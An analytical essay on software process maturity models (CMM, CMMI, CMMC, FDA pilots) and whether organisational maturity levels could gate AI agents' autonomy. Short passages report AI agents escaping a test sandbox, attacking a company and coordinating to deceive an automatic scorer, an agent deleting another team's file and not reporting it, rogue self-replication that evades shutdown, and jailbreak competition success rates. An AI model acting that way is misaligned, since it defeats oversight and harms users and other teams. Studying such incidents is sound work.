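However, all 13 organisations had good experiences with the CMM, and the data came from divisions and projects that had succeeded. Herbsleb and colleagues said they did not know how typical the results were, and offered them as a sign of what is possible in a supportive environment. A company can take encouragement from the results, but a regulator cannot use the medians to estimate what an average company gains.

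Factors other than maturity level explain some of the largest gains. The 67% rise in productivity came mainly from comparing two projects that built very similar applications with many of the same staff, and people usually work faster the second time they build something. The next largest rise, 58%, included reused code, and without it the rise was 28%. One of the two largest falls in defect reports began just after a major release, when there was a lot of new code that could contain defects, and the other started from an unusually bad baseline.

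The reported savings are also on the high side, because the costs usually included improvement staff, assessments and training, but not the time that other staff spent putting new procedures into practice. Few organisations supplied figures for all four of effort, size, time and quality, so an organisation could have improved on one measure and got worse on another without this appearing in the figures.

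The case studies are more convincing about particular practices. At the Phoenix site of Bull HN, a computer company, programmers began reading each other's repairs before release, and defective repairs fell by half. Yet only about 13% of these inspections found anything. Herbsleb and colleagues suggest that programmers may have worked more carefully because they knew a colleague would read their repairs, or that other improvements were already preventing mistakes.

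The same site also used its own records to decide to skip a check. In one project, inspectors found about half as many defects as in similar earlier projects, which could have meant that the code was good or that the inspectors were careless. The team ran full tests on a small sample of modules, found no defects, and skipped the same tests on the rest, saving 1.5 person-years. More than a year of later testing found only eight defects, and the site judged that it had made a good decision. Assessors had rated the site at level 1 in 1990 and at level 2 about two years later. The site could use measurements from a project to justify dropping a check in that project long before it reached a high maturity level.

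El Emam and Goldenson judged in their later review that assessments can be an effective tool for process improvement. Goldenson worked at the institute that created the CMM, but the Bull HN case supports their conclusion. An assessment can help a company find its weak practices even if the grade doesn't reliably predict how its next project will go.

### 83,379 goals that companies chose themselves

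CMMI Institute's *CMMI Technical Report* (2026) contains the largest recent collection of before-and-after results. It covers 83,379 performance objectives from 24,246 appraisals between 2020 and 2025. Companies had achieved 88% of the objectives and expected to achieve another 4% soon. CMMI Institute's headline figure of "92% goal achievement" includes the 4% not yet achieved.

Each appraised unit chose its own objectives and reported its figures before and after. The appraisal team then checked the improvements, which can catch invented numbers but can't show why a number changed.

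The average results for some popular measures were:

| Measure | Mean improvement | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Defect density | 22% | 18% |
| Productivity | 13% | 10% |
| Difference between planned and actual schedule | 13% | 7% |
| On-time delivery | 9% | 6% |
| Customer satisfaction | 8% | 6% |

For defect density, CMMI Institute gives a mean of 22% in its table and about 28% in the accompanying text, without explaining the difference. It left out the top tenth of results for each measure to keep extreme claims from distorting the averages, which is sensible and lowers them. It does not say how it treated units whose defect density rose.

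The 88% depends heavily on how hard the goals were. A company that aims to cut defects by 5% and manages 6% counts as a success, while one that aims for 40% and manages 25% counts as a failure, even though it improved about four times as much. Staff who know that an appraiser will look at the result have a reason to set easier goals.

The choice of measure can also make quality appear to improve. Companies naturally set goals for whatever has recently gone badly. A company might average 100 defects per release but vary between 80 and 120 by chance. After a release with 120, its managers set a goal of cutting defects by 15%. The next release has the usual 100, a 17% fall, so the company meets its goal without changing anything. If the managers had set the goal after a release with 80, the same result would have looked like a serious failure.

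The appraisal may filter out failures. CMMI Institute says appraisal teams must see and confirm performance improvements, especially at the higher levels. A company with no improvement to show may therefore postpone its appraisal or not get the rating it wanted. If so, the 88% partly reflects which companies are in the data, and it does not measure a new adopter's chance of success.

The 22% fall in defect density has no comparison group of companies that did not use CMMI. Software tools changed a lot between 2020 and 2025, and defect density may have fallen at many of those companies too. If it fell by 18% there, CMMI users would be ahead by only four points. If it did not fall, the whole 22% might be due to CMMI or to the managers' decision to work on defects. A company can set a goal for defects and measure its progress without paying for an appraisal.

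The report also does not compare results by maturity level, and almost all the appraisals in 2025 were for level 3 or level 5. It provides no evidence that a company at level 5 improves more than one at level 3, or has fewer defects to begin with. A 22% fall could take one company from 2 defects per 1,000 lines to 1.6 and another from 20 to 15.6, and the second would still be far worse.

A further doubt is that about 72% of the appraised units had no more than 50 employees, and El Emam and Birk found only weak links between well-run processes and project performance in organisations with 50 or fewer IT staff. The institute's results could mean that the current model works better for small organisations than the older one did, but without a comparison group, it is equally possible that small companies would have met their goals anyway.

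CMMI Institute could answer some of these questions with its own records. It could publish results by level and size, include goals that companies abandoned, and compare units in their first year of CMMI with similar units that had signed up but not yet started. Both groups would have the same interest in improvement and the same access to new tools.

Such a comparison would still reveal little about accidents. Of the 83,379 objectives, almost 19% concerned defect density, but only 248 concerned security and 50 concerned safety. Companies that wanted to show improvement therefore hardly ever chose the results closest to the harm an unsupervised agent might do.

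## What happens when contracts or lighter regulation depend on a level?

Once a maturity level decides what a company's agents may do, the company has a reason to look mature whether or not it is. The US Defense Department has used maturity levels in choosing contractors since 1987. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since run two programmes that linked an appraisal of a company to lighter regulation of its medical devices. These are the closest precedents for tying agents' autonomy to an organisation's maturity.

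### What passing is worth

An insurer that supervises its claims agent badly could save $300,000 a year by letting the agent work alone, but it needs level 3 to do so. It could reach level 3 by spending $250,000 a year on real controls, such as live monitoring and enough engineers to read every repair. Or it could spend $40,000 a year on policies, training records and rehearsed interviews. If assessors can't tell the difference, the insurer gains $50,000 a year from real controls and $260,000 from the paperwork. Real controls are more profitable only if they also save the insurer more than $210,000 a year in losses. Harm to customers counts towards that sum only if the customers sue or leave.

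Other insurers face the same choice. Imagine 1,000 of them, of which 200 supervise agents well. Assessors pass 90% of the capable insurers that apply and 10% of the incapable ones. While the level brings no reward, 100 of each kind apply, mostly to find out how to improve. The value of the certificate to an outsider is

share capable = capable insurers that pass ÷ all insurers that pass

This share falls as passing becomes valuable:

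| Situation | Applicants (capable / incapable) | Passes (capable / incapable) | Share capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 100 / 100 | 90 / 10 | 90% |
| A reward, so every insurer applies | 200 / 800 | 180 / 80 | 69% |
| Incapable insurers also rehearse, and 30% of them pass | 200 / 800 | 180 / 240 | 43% |
| The same, but 200 incapable insurers build real controls first | 400 / 600 | 360 / 180 | 67% |

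The share falls from 90% to 69% without any deception. The assessors are as good as before, but far more incapable insurers now apply. Rehearsal then lowers the share to 43%. A researcher who had studied level 3 insurers before the reward was introduced would greatly overestimate those that reached level 3 afterwards.

Even when only 43% of the insurers that pass are capable, the gate does some good. It stops 560 of the 800 incapable insurers from running unsupervised agents, though it also stops 20 capable ones. If the reward also persuades 200 insurers to build real controls, the number of capable insurers doubles, although the certificate is still less informative than it was at the start. Whether a gate is worthwhile therefore depends a lot on how many companies respond by improving and how many by rehearsing for the assessment.

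A company can also choose which unit is assessed. An insurer with 3,000 developers might put forward a well-run unit of 40 and then advertise the result under the company's name. If the reward starts at level 3, the insurer has no further reason to go beyond that level unless level 5 brings another reward.

### The Pentagon's level 3 policy

The Defense Department turned to capability evaluations because it had lost money and time by misjudging contractors' ability to write software, as O'Connell (2000) recounts in *Can you trust software capability evaluations?* The Software Engineering Institute told its evaluators not to base contract recommendations on the grades. In 1999 the department nevertheless set a particular grade as its goal.

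Jacques Gansler, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, set the policy in a memo of 26 October 1999, which ISACA's *CMMI Acquisition Handbook* (2025) reprints in full. The policy covered companies that wrote or upgraded software for the department's largest acquisition programmes. Each company had to undergo an evaluation, and the department's goal was, "at a minimum", full compliance with CMM level 3 or an equivalent.

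A contractor below level 3 could still take part if it wrote a plan and schedule for fixing the weaknesses the evaluators had found, and the programme manager approved them. The level was also one consideration among several, since Gansler wanted contractors with experience of similar systems and a good record on past work. Evaluators had to examine the business unit that would do the work, and he encouraged buyers to reuse earlier results only if they were less than two years old.

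The policy lasted three years. Interim guidance issued in October 2002 replaced it, according to *Using CMMI with Defense Acquisition* (Jarzombek, 2002), a briefing by the department's deputy director for software-intensive systems. The new guidance did not explicitly mention process maturity. The department now wanted programme managers to have a choice of methods. Bidders could compete regardless of their appraisal results, which would inform the buyer's decision and help it plan for risks. Jarzombek thought the department's policy was unlikely to name any model again.

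The department still believed in maturity models. It remained a main sponsor of CMMI, and Jarzombek repeated the claim that projects below level 3 normally overrun their budgets and schedules. His office had surveyed the largest programmes and found that they had implemented the level 3 policy, though parts of it needed clarifying. The change came with a wider effort to decentralise decisions and let managers adapt the rules to each programme. It suggests that even buyers who believed in the levels saw good reasons to leave the final decision to someone who knew the project.

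They also had trouble checking the levels bidders claimed. Route Fifty's *Maintain control* (2002) reported that a level was much easier to claim than to verify, because auditors certified by the institute, rather than the institute itself, conferred it. The institute was then starting to register appraisals in which government staff had taken part. To qualify, an appraisal needed a leader independent of the company and at least one government team member who was an authorised lead appraiser or a candidate for that role. But Jarzombek warned that registration did not validate the level or guarantee the company's performance.

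In the late 2000s the institute tightened appraisals at levels 4 and 5 by requiring a separate certification for the people who led them. In 2010 it rewrote the practices for those levels to make them clearer. In the insurers' example, cutting the pass rate of rehearsed but incapable companies from 30% to 10% would raise the share of passing companies that are capable from 43% to 69%. Cutting the pass rate to 5% would raise that share to 82%. But stricter appraisers could do little about a company that showed them only its best unit.

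### What buyers ask for now

Individual buyers still write levels into contracts, and ISACA offers them model clauses. One requires a supplier to reach level 3 by the time the contract is awarded. Another requires the main contractor to hold level 5, and its subcontractors at least level 3, throughout the contract. Neither clause lets a supplier offer a plan to fix its weaknesses instead, as Gansler's policy did, so both are closer to a true gate than his policy was.

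ISACA advises buyers to request the appraisal's number and expiry date, the disclosure statement, the final findings and the performance report. It also advises them to check that the appraisal covered the division that will do the work, because "an unrelated portion of the organization may have received the appraisal". Gansler had required the same check 25 years earlier.

It is hard to tell how much money depends on these clauses. ISACA values contracts with CMMI requirements at more than $378 million in the 2021–22 federal budget and at $1.7 trillion over their whole life. The second figure is about 4,500 times the first, so at least one of them is probably wrong.

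### Cybersecurity levels without the maturity

The Defense Department has since set a stricter requirement for cybersecurity, called Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The first version, from January 2020, had five levels and graded both a contractor's security practices and the maturity of the processes behind them. In November 2021 the department cut the levels to three by dropping the two intermediate ones. It also dropped all the process maturity requirements and relied on existing federal security standards instead of adding practices of its own. It wanted to simplify the rules and lower costs, especially for small contractors.

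The level a contractor needs now depends on how sensitive its government information is. Level 2, for example, has 110 security requirements. The department began putting CMMC into new contracts in November 2025. Under its timetable, outside certification at level 2 became a more general requirement on 10 November 2026, and the rules are to apply to all relevant contracts by November 2028.

CMMC thus no longer measures maturity, though it keeps the word in its name. It is now closer to a direct test of the controls an agent needs than to a rule based on a CMMI level. Contractors could still rehearse for the assessment, particularly where they may assess themselves, but the assessor has something more definite to check.

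### Three-quarters at level 3, a quarter at level 5

CMMI Institute reports that 75% of appraisals in 2025 were for level 3 and 24% were for level 5. Levels 1, 2 and 4 made up the remaining 1%. China had 79.4% of the appraised units, the United States 9.5% and India 6.8%.

If companies asked assessors to determine their level, many more of them should turn out to be at level 2. Of the 25 Air Force projects that El Emam and Goldenson reanalysed, 14 belonged to contractors at level 1 or 2. The institute calls levels 3 and 5 the "most widely chosen", which suggests that a company now usually picks a level and then arranges an appraisal to confirm it.

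One explanation for the lack of level 1 results is that companies wait until they are ready, since few would pay for a certificate that puts them at level 1. But a company that was ready for level 2 could still be appraised at that level and continue from there. Hardly any do, so a level 2 certificate presumably isn't worth the price to them.

Contract rules would explain that better, because they often specify level 3 or level 5, as ISACA's model clauses do. The fall in American appraisals in 2025 is further evidence that contracts matter. CMMI Institute attributes it mainly to the government shutdown and the disruption of federal contracting by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. The disruption should have affected demand less if American companies had wanted appraisals mostly to improve their work.

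Similar incentives exist in China. Public tenders there often award points for a CMMI rating, and ministries and local governments have offered companies grants towards getting one. Such rewards may well help to explain why China has about four-fifths of the appraised units. But they cannot explain the whole pattern of levels. Even if every appraisal at levels 1, 2 and 4 had taken place outside China, those levels would make up only about 5% of appraisals in the rest of the world:

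1% ÷ 20.6% ≈ 5%

At least 95% of appraisals outside China were therefore also for level 3 or level 5. CMMI Institute does not break the levels down by country, so we can't tell whether Chinese companies favour level 3 more than others do. A good test of the subsidies' effect would be to track appraisals in a city before and after it introduced or withdrew a grant. If the grants matter, appraisals should cluster just after a grant begins, at the level it pays for.

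Level 4 may be rare for the more innocent reason that a company that has managed it needs little more to reach level 5. Jung and Goldenson found that the process areas at levels 4 and 5 rose and fell together.

Whatever the cause, this spread makes the level a poor test of which companies should qualify. A rule that required at least level 3 would admit 99% of the companies appraised in 2025, so it would mostly separate companies that had bought an appraisal from those that had not.

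### A certificate for customers far away

A level could still be useful to customers if it were cheaper for capable companies to obtain than for incapable ones. The economist Michael Spence made this argument about education in 1973. An employer can learn something about a worker from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that able students find degrees easier to get than other students do.

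Such a signal was useful to Indian software exporters because they were selling to American and European companies that could not easily visit their offices or judge their work in advance. Indian companies were among the first to reach level 5. CMMI Institute still promotes levels partly as a way to gain credibility with customers and stand out from competitors.

A maturity certificate can stop distinguishing capable firms from incapable ones if it becomes too valuable or too easy to obtain. Suppose level 5 costs a capable exporter $100,000 and an incapable one $500,000, and brings in contracts that add $300,000 in profit. Only the capable exporter gains from getting it, so customers can rely on the certificate. If the added profit rises to $600,000, both exporters gain and customers can no longer use the certificate to tell them apart. The same happens if the profit stays at $300,000 but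 consultants learn to get an incapable exporter through the appraisal for $200,000.

An exporter's sales might rise after level 5 certification because its software is better, because customers believe it is, or because customers' purchasing rules require the level. The increase alone would not show which explanation applied. Defect counts would be a better test of software quality, and they varied widely across the 37 projects that Agrawal and Chari studied at four level 5 outsourcing firms. Once most large exporters have level 5, a customer can use it to exclude the few that don't, but not to choose among the rest.

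A writer in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's likened software companies that cite their CMM level as proof of a superior product to Canadians who boasted that their country topped a United Nations index. The UN had designed the index to classify countries for development programmes, and its officials repeatedly rebuked the Canadians for boasting about it.

### Precertifying the maker of medical software

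In 2017 the FDA began a pilot that closely resembled an organisational gate. Software that diagnoses or treats patients can change every few weeks, while the FDA's system of reviewing each device dates from 1976. Under the proposed Software Precertification programme, or Pre-Cert, the agency would first appraise the company. As FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes, the agency would then decide whether each of the company's products needed review before sale. Any review would be shorter than usual, and the company would monitor how the product performed in use.

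Nine companies took part in the pilot. The FDA appraised twelve aspects of how they worked, including leadership, risk management, control over changes, testing and maintenance. It also collected about 250 measures that companies could use to monitor themselves and sorted them into nine groups. These groups included complaints, defects, security and rollbacks, in which a company withdraws a faulty release. The final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022), concludes that the agency learned more from following such measures over time than from reading the company's procedures alone.

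During the pilot, every real application went through the normal process rather than the lighter route. Reviewers assembled mock applications that combined an appraisal with a shorter review and compared them with the normal process. The pilot therefore could not show whether products from precertified companies would have harmed more or fewer patients.

Some of the obstacles were legal. A law on government paperwork places restrictions on asking ten or more people or companies for the same information, so the FDA included only nine companies in the pilot. It could not compel the nine to supply more than existing law required. It also had to limit the formal tests to one route to market, De Novo classification, and few of the participants' devices qualified for it. Any special conditions it attached to a device approved this way would also have applied to similar devices from companies outside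 the pilot.

Other problems would have arisen under any law. The FDA deliberately did not fix its criteria before the first appraisals because it wanted to learn what to look for. As a result, the findings were too vague to support decisions about products. The companies also worked in such different ways that information from them was hard to combine. Reviewers could use a plain statement that a company was precertified or a detailed account of its appraisal, but medium-length summaries only raised more questions, especially among reviewers who had not seen an appraisal.

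The most important finding for a gate is that an appraisal of the company could not replace reviews of each device's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. The FDA found these reviews particularly valuable for new or riskier devices. It thought an appraisal could still save reviewers from examining the same development process again for every product. Even for low-risk devices, though, the agency needed more work before it could say which, if any, were safe to release based on an appraisal alone.

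For the insurer, the same division of labour would mean examining its incident team and identity system once for all its agents, then testing each agent on its own task.

The FDA concluded that it could not run its programme for appraising companies under its existing powers, but argued that a new law could allow a version with defined criteria, trained appraisal teams and continuing data from the companies. Product reviews could then be shorter and focus on what can be learned only from the product.

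### Fewer inspections, with no level required

The FDA's second programme used CMMI itself. It began in January 2018 as a pilot for factories that make medical devices, and later became the Voluntary Improvement Program. Before the pilot began, the agency asked the Defense Department and companies in several industries what had gone wrong when they used CMMI.

CMMI Institute's *Case for Quality Voluntary Manufacturing and Product Quality Pilot Program Results* describes the main problems. When organisations had to reach a set level to get a benefit, the level became one more rule to comply with, and they adopted practices they could not keep up. When managers imposed the model from above as a checklist, staff behaved in ways that didn't reflect how they normally worked. Formal appraisals for a rating diverted effort from improvement to producing documents for the assessors. This evidence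 comes from people's experience rather than measurements, but CMMI Institute had little reason to exaggerate the faults of its own model.

The FDA therefore offered benefits without requiring any particular level. A site could join if it had a good inspection record from the past five years. It then had to undergo an annual appraisal, report measurements quarterly and tell the agency promptly about safety problems. In return, the FDA would skip routine inspections of the site and some of its usual inspections before approving a device. It also aimed to review manufacturing changes in five business days instead of 30 calendar days, and production transfers to another site in ten business days instead of 180 calendar days.

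Appraisers covered 11 of CMMI's 25 practice areas, mostly up to level 2. They spent about a week at the site and talked mainly to the people doing the work. Here too, the appraisal supplemented the FDA's checks on products. Appraisers did not assess risk management, partly because the FDA already examined it when reviewing each product.

The FDA tried to discourage rehearsal by not giving sites the details of the model or the appraisers' questions. Sites prepared anyway, as they would for an inspection, and the appraisers typically needed a day to win their trust. CMMI Institute later arranged for experienced participants to advise new ones and began training companies' staff in the method. These steps made the appraisals less intimidating, but secrecy would do little to prevent rehearsal in a long-running programme where a lot depended on the result.

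Even without a required level, companies tried to supply what they thought the regulator wanted. When the FDA asked for whichever measurements they already used, many sent compliance figures, such as the share of corrective actions finished on time. Companies were then asked, on a new form, to connect each measurement to a goal for safety, effectiveness, reliability or availability. After that, they sent more useful figures, such as the rate of faulty parts from suppliers and the share of products made correctly the first time.

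The appraisals also found decoupling at sites with good inspection records. Every manufacturer must have a system for correcting problems and preventing them from recurring, but the pooled results showed that companies had built these systems more to demonstrate compliance than to solve problems. The sites' inspection records had not revealed this.

By June 2019, 46 sites from 23 companies were active. By the time of its slides *Case for Quality Update*, the FDA had waived 45 routine inspections and four pre-approval inspections. It reviewed 66% of 98 manufacturing changes in under five business days. Its target for reviewing production moves proved too ambitious, as the first three reviews took 95, 23 and 13 days.

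The evidence on quality is weaker. CMMI Institute reports improvements of 11% to 46% in "quality performance" over a year, but there was no comparison group, and the sites had good records before they joined. In a survey of 236 people who had taken part in appraisals, 85% said the method directly helped product quality. Some of the reported benefits also came from the lighter regulation itself. For instance, CMMI Institute counts 882 high-risk patients who received treatment because the FDA had reviewed changes about 21 days faster. A faster review could have helped those patients without an appraisal.

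Very few inspections took place that could have revealed a decline. The FDA inspected two sites by mistake, because word of their participation had not reached its investigators, and three more because of possible safety problems. It found no violations in any of the five. If these had been random checks of similar sites, the 95% upper bound on the share with violations would be

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

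The five inspections are reassuring but come nowhere near showing that a regulator can safely stop looking.

The FDA promises less under the permanent programme. Its 2023 guidance, *Fostering Medical Device Improvement*, says only that the agency may consider a site's appraisal when planning inspections, and the FDA keeps the power to inspect any site at any time. It aims to review quality improvements in 10 calendar days and production moves in 25. Appraisers send the agency a score for each practice area but issue no overall rating or certificate, so a company has no level to advertise. The FDA can remove a site from the programme if it gives false information or does not deal with a safety problem.

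Companies pay for their own appraisals. Some dropped out early in the pilot because of the cost, according to *Cost concerns loom over success of CDRH quality*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. CMMI Institute responded by lowering prices for small manufacturers. Most of those who stay seem satisfied. Craven (2025), in *MedCon*, reports a survey of 362 people in which 95% said the appraisal had found ways to improve product quality and 83% said it added value to their organisation.

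One of the satisfied participants was Roseanne Leaupepe, who manages quality systems at Fisher & Paykel Healthcare. Her company was in its sixth year of taking part and had kept the same lead appraiser throughout. She thought this had made a huge difference, because the appraiser understood the business well enough to help find the causes of its problems. That works when a company can admit its weaknesses without losing a contract or a permission. If its agents' autonomy depended on the grade, the company would have a reason to hide those weaknesses, and a regulator would have to worry about an appraiser who had worked with the same paying client for six years. The regulator could insist on a new appraiser each time, but then the company would lose much of what Leaupepe valued.

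## Do findings about software projects carry over to AI agents?

The people in the studies so far wrote software, maintained it or made medical devices, and almost none of them supervised AI agents. Some of the findings should carry over, because the practices behind the maturity levels address many of the ways agents fail. A company's maturity level itself carries over less well, because it lasts longer than the agents it would govern and because researchers tested it against a milder kind of harm. Direct evidence that well-governed companies have fewer accidents with agents comes mostly from simulations, which can't settle the question.

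### Faults that projects and agents share

Suppose the insurer's claims agent starts paying the wrong amounts after an update on Tuesday. Staff need to know what changed, who approved it, whether anyone tested it and how to restore Monday's version. They would need to know the same things if a programmer had made the mistake. Change control, testing and review help whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code.

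*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a similar case from banking. Banks already govern their statistical models by listing every model, having independent staff challenge it, monitoring it in use and documenting their decisions. The book argues that this process "transfers with high fidelity" to agents. The list becomes a register that ranks each agent by its autonomy, whether staff can reverse its actions and how much damage it could do. One team builds the agent, an independent team assesses its risk, and auditors form a third line of defence.

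That is a good reason to use the process, but it does not show that a bank with a higher grade for the process will have fewer incidents. The process also covers only one institution's reliance on one agent, and the book treats it as a foundation for wider controls. If 200 insurers with good grades run the same model, a single fault in it could hit all of them on the same morning, and nobody could have seen that risk from their grades.

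AgentStripes, the model that Naik and colleagues built to grade single releases of agents, also shows this overlap. They derived most of its 40 capabilities from documented failures of agents and from existing practice. A CMM assessor from the 1990s would recognise many of them, such as fixed versions of the parts an agent depends on, automated tests and documented releases. But a company could do all the familiar ones well and still have none of those that would be new to that assessor, such as requiring an agent to treat the text of a web page as data, never as instructions.

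### Average defects and rare disasters

The CMM studies measured defects, delays and costs, which nearly every project has, whereas a gate on agents' autonomy is largely meant to prevent very rare events.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped their offline environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The average number of defects per 1,000 lines of code is of very little use in estimating the chance of such an incident.

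Studies the size of the CMM ones could not have detected an effect on such events. Suppose a severe incident strikes 2% of level 1 companies each year but only 1% of level 3 companies. Halving the risk would be a large benefit. Shah's comparison of those levels had 9 projects at level 1 and 14 at level 3. If each were a company that researchers watched for a year, the chance of seeing no severe incident anywhere would be

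0.98⁹ × 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 0.72

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 companies at each level for a year.

Companies with fewer ordinary faults may still have fewer disasters, because staff who read their logs for small errors are more likely to notice the start of a big one. But faults and disasters need not fall at the same rate. Hewlett-Packard's improvement programme cut defects overall much more than critical and serious ones.

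Hostile events differ in another way. The CMM relies on repeatable processes, whereas an attacker looks for the case that a process handles badly. The AI safety company Gray Swan ran a public competition in November 2026 in which people tried to get AI models past their safeguards. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of them succeeded. A failure rate of 2.8% might be acceptable in an ordinary process. But if every attempt had that chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who tried 50 times would get through with probability

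1 − 0.972⁵⁰ ≈ 0.76

A good security team could notice the tenth attempt and block the sender. That is an ability of the organisation, so it supports judging organisations. But the studies of CMM levels did not measure it, and a company can be very good at planning projects without it.

Some events may be beyond any one company's controls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses "rogue replication", in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. It places this risk at the edge of what companies that deploy agents can address through governance. Once the copies are running in an open environment, no single party has the authority to shut them all down, and a company's incident team could not switch off other people's machines. The company's controls could still help prevent the first escape.

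### A three-year rating and last week's model

A CMMI benchmark rating is valid for three years, or up to five with an extension. Between 10 and 18 November 2026, Gray Swan listed five new models from Google and OpenAI alone. The insurer will not adopt every new model, but before its rating expires, its claims agent will probably be running on a model that did not exist at the time of the appraisal.

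A rating that lasts for years makes some sense for a company's procedures and habits, which usually change more slowly than its software. The engineer who reviews repairs may well keep her job for five years. But a long-lasting rating becomes a problem when it also determines what a new agent may do.

The usual remedy is change control, in which staff test and approve a change before it takes effect. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that banks' procedures assume a model's internal settings and its kinds of input and output stay the same until somebody records a change, and that agents can break this assumption without triggering a review. If the insurer's agent chooses its own tools and reads notes left by other agents, it may do things on Friday that it could not have done on Monday, even though nobody has released a change. Naik and colleagues add that a provider can change the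 underlying model without notice, in which case even a level 3 company's excellent change procedure would never start.

AgentStripes results therefore expire much sooner than CMMI results. A result lapses when the developer releases a new version of the agent. Ratings from running the agent also lapse if the service that supplies its model changes, and anyone reusing a result after twelve months has to repeat the assessment. Even with these rules, Naik and colleagues say nobody should use a level to accept an agent for deployment or to predict incidents, because no evidence yet supports either use.

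Vague instructions are a further problem. In the 20-year study of one inventory system, higher maturity improved pre-release quality less when the requirements were ambiguous, and people often give an agent its task in a single sentence. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A reviewer with only "free up some space" to go by may not spot the mistake either.

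The parallel is loose, since the inventory study measured requirements for large projects, not one-line requests. It still suggests that limits on an agent's access are more likely to transfer than reviews. A reviewer needs to know what the agent was supposed to do, while an account that cannot delete other teams' files protects them even if the request was badly written.

### Simulated companies with simulated incidents

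The most impressive figures supporting governance levels for agents come from a simulation. *Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) proposes the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model (AAGMM), which has five levels and covers 12 areas of governance. It addresses "agent sprawl", in which a company accumulates agents that duplicate each other, have no owner or hold more permissions than they need. Acharya simulated five business scenarios at each level, for a total of 750 runs. Simulated companies at levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at level 1, and completed 32.6% more tasks effectively.

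If a simulated company has fewer incidents at level 5 than at level 1, this must be because of the rules the modeller wrote, whether they lower the incident rate directly or indirectly, for example through faster detection. The 96.4% figure therefore follows from a theory about governance. It would be evidence about real companies only to the extent that those companies' records supported the rules, and Naik and colleagues describe the AAGMM as validated "by simulation only".

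The statistics do not help with this. Acharya reports p-values below 0.001 for the differences between all the levels. A small p-value means the gap is unlikely to come from random variation between runs. If the simulation's rules make level 5 even slightly better than level 4, anyone can obtain a p-value that small by running it enough times.

The differences are also suspiciously clean compared with real data. Acharya reports effect sizes above 2, meaning that the averages for two levels are more than two standard deviations apart. If results at each level follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen company at the higher level will do better than one at the lower level at least 92% of the time. In Shah's data on real projects, the figure for levels 5 and 3 was only about 56%, and defect density was 16% lower at level 5 than at level 1. Incidents and defects are different measures, so the figures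 need not match, but no study of real software projects found such a clear separation between companies at different levels.

A second simulation, of hospitals, lets readers trace the benefit back to the inputs. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, propose a framework called Unified Agent Lifecycle Management (UALM), which combines a register of agents, rules for settling conflicts between them, limits on patient data, software that enforces policy, and a procedure for retiring agents. They invented three hospital organisations, small, medium and large, and simulated each for six months under four kinds of governance, 1,000 times each.

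Every month, each agent had some chance of going wrong in one of seven ways. For example, it had a basic 8% chance of drifting outside its approved role and a 5% chance of losing its owner. Prakash and colleagues then assumed how often each kind of governance would catch such events:

| Governance | Assumed share of events caught |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| A register of agents only | 85% of duplicate agents, 70% of ownerless ones, few other events |
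| A generic AI risk framework | 25% to 50% |
| UALM | 78% to 92% |

UALM came out best on all seven measures and reduced incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance. It could hardly have done otherwise. The simulation phased UALM in, from 50% of its full effect in the first month to 97% in the sixth, an average of 78%. Multiplying the assumptions gives

average share caught = 0.78 × (0.78 to 0.92) ≈ 0.61 to 0.72

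Prakash and colleagues report "observed" detection rates of 62% to 74%, but these are essentially the numbers that went into the simulation. The small difference probably arises because the hospitals acquired more agents over time, which gave the later months more weight.

They also tested the result's robustness by making events more or less common and the number of agents grow faster or slower. UALM's advantage stayed at 56% or more. But all four kinds of governance were subject to the same conditions, so changing those conditions hardly affects the percentage difference. Varying the detection rates would have been a stronger test, for instance by assuming that UALM catches 50% of events.

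Prakash and colleagues varied how quickly the framework took hold. In the medium-sized organisation, incidents per agent per month rose from 0.111 to 0.186 when adoption stalled partway. They say this erased about 80% of the benefit. But the 60% reduction they report implies a rate of about 0.28 with no governance, so stalling seems to have erased closer to 45%.

The maturity model has a separate problem, because it uses the incident rate as a criterion for each level. Level 2 requires no more than 0.10 incidents per agent per month, level 3 no more than 0.05 and level 4 no more than 0.02. Organisations at higher levels therefore have fewer incidents by definition. A hospital could sensibly use such targets to manage its agents, but the resulting levels are not evidence that maturity prevents incidents.

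Even among hospitals that follow the same invented rules, a warning sign that works at one size can fail at another. Without governance, the share of ownerless agents in one month correlated with the next month's incident rate at 0.60 in the medium hospital and a little over 0.4 in the small one, but at about −0.47 in the large one. Prakash and colleagues suggest that incidents in the large hospital levelled off while the number of neglected agents kept rising.

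Prakash and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the results projections, list their assumptions, and say that no data yet exist from hospitals that use UALM. The simulation can help a hospital see which controls would matter if the assumptions were right, but it cannot test the assumptions themselves.

### What companies report about themselves

Most evidence from real companies comes from surveys, which mostly measure confidence. *Context Engineering* (2026) cites a Deloitte survey of 3,235 directors and senior executives in 24 countries. Only 21% of companies had a mature model for governing agents, while about three-quarters planned to deploy agents within two years. These figures fit Fogel's impression that deployment is moving faster than governance, but they don't show whether companies with a mature model have fewer incidents.

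The people answering may not know, either. Wiz's *What is AI agent sprawl?* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations were highly confident that they could see their AI workloads. Yet 82% had found agents they did not know about in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. If both figures describe the same organisations, at least half of them were confident and had also been surprised:

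68% + 82% − 100% = 50%

Wiz sells security software and benefits from alarming figures, but the comparison is still a good reason to distrust self-assessed levels. A company can also overrate itself in good faith, because if it never searches for unknown agents, it won't find any and can stay confident for years.

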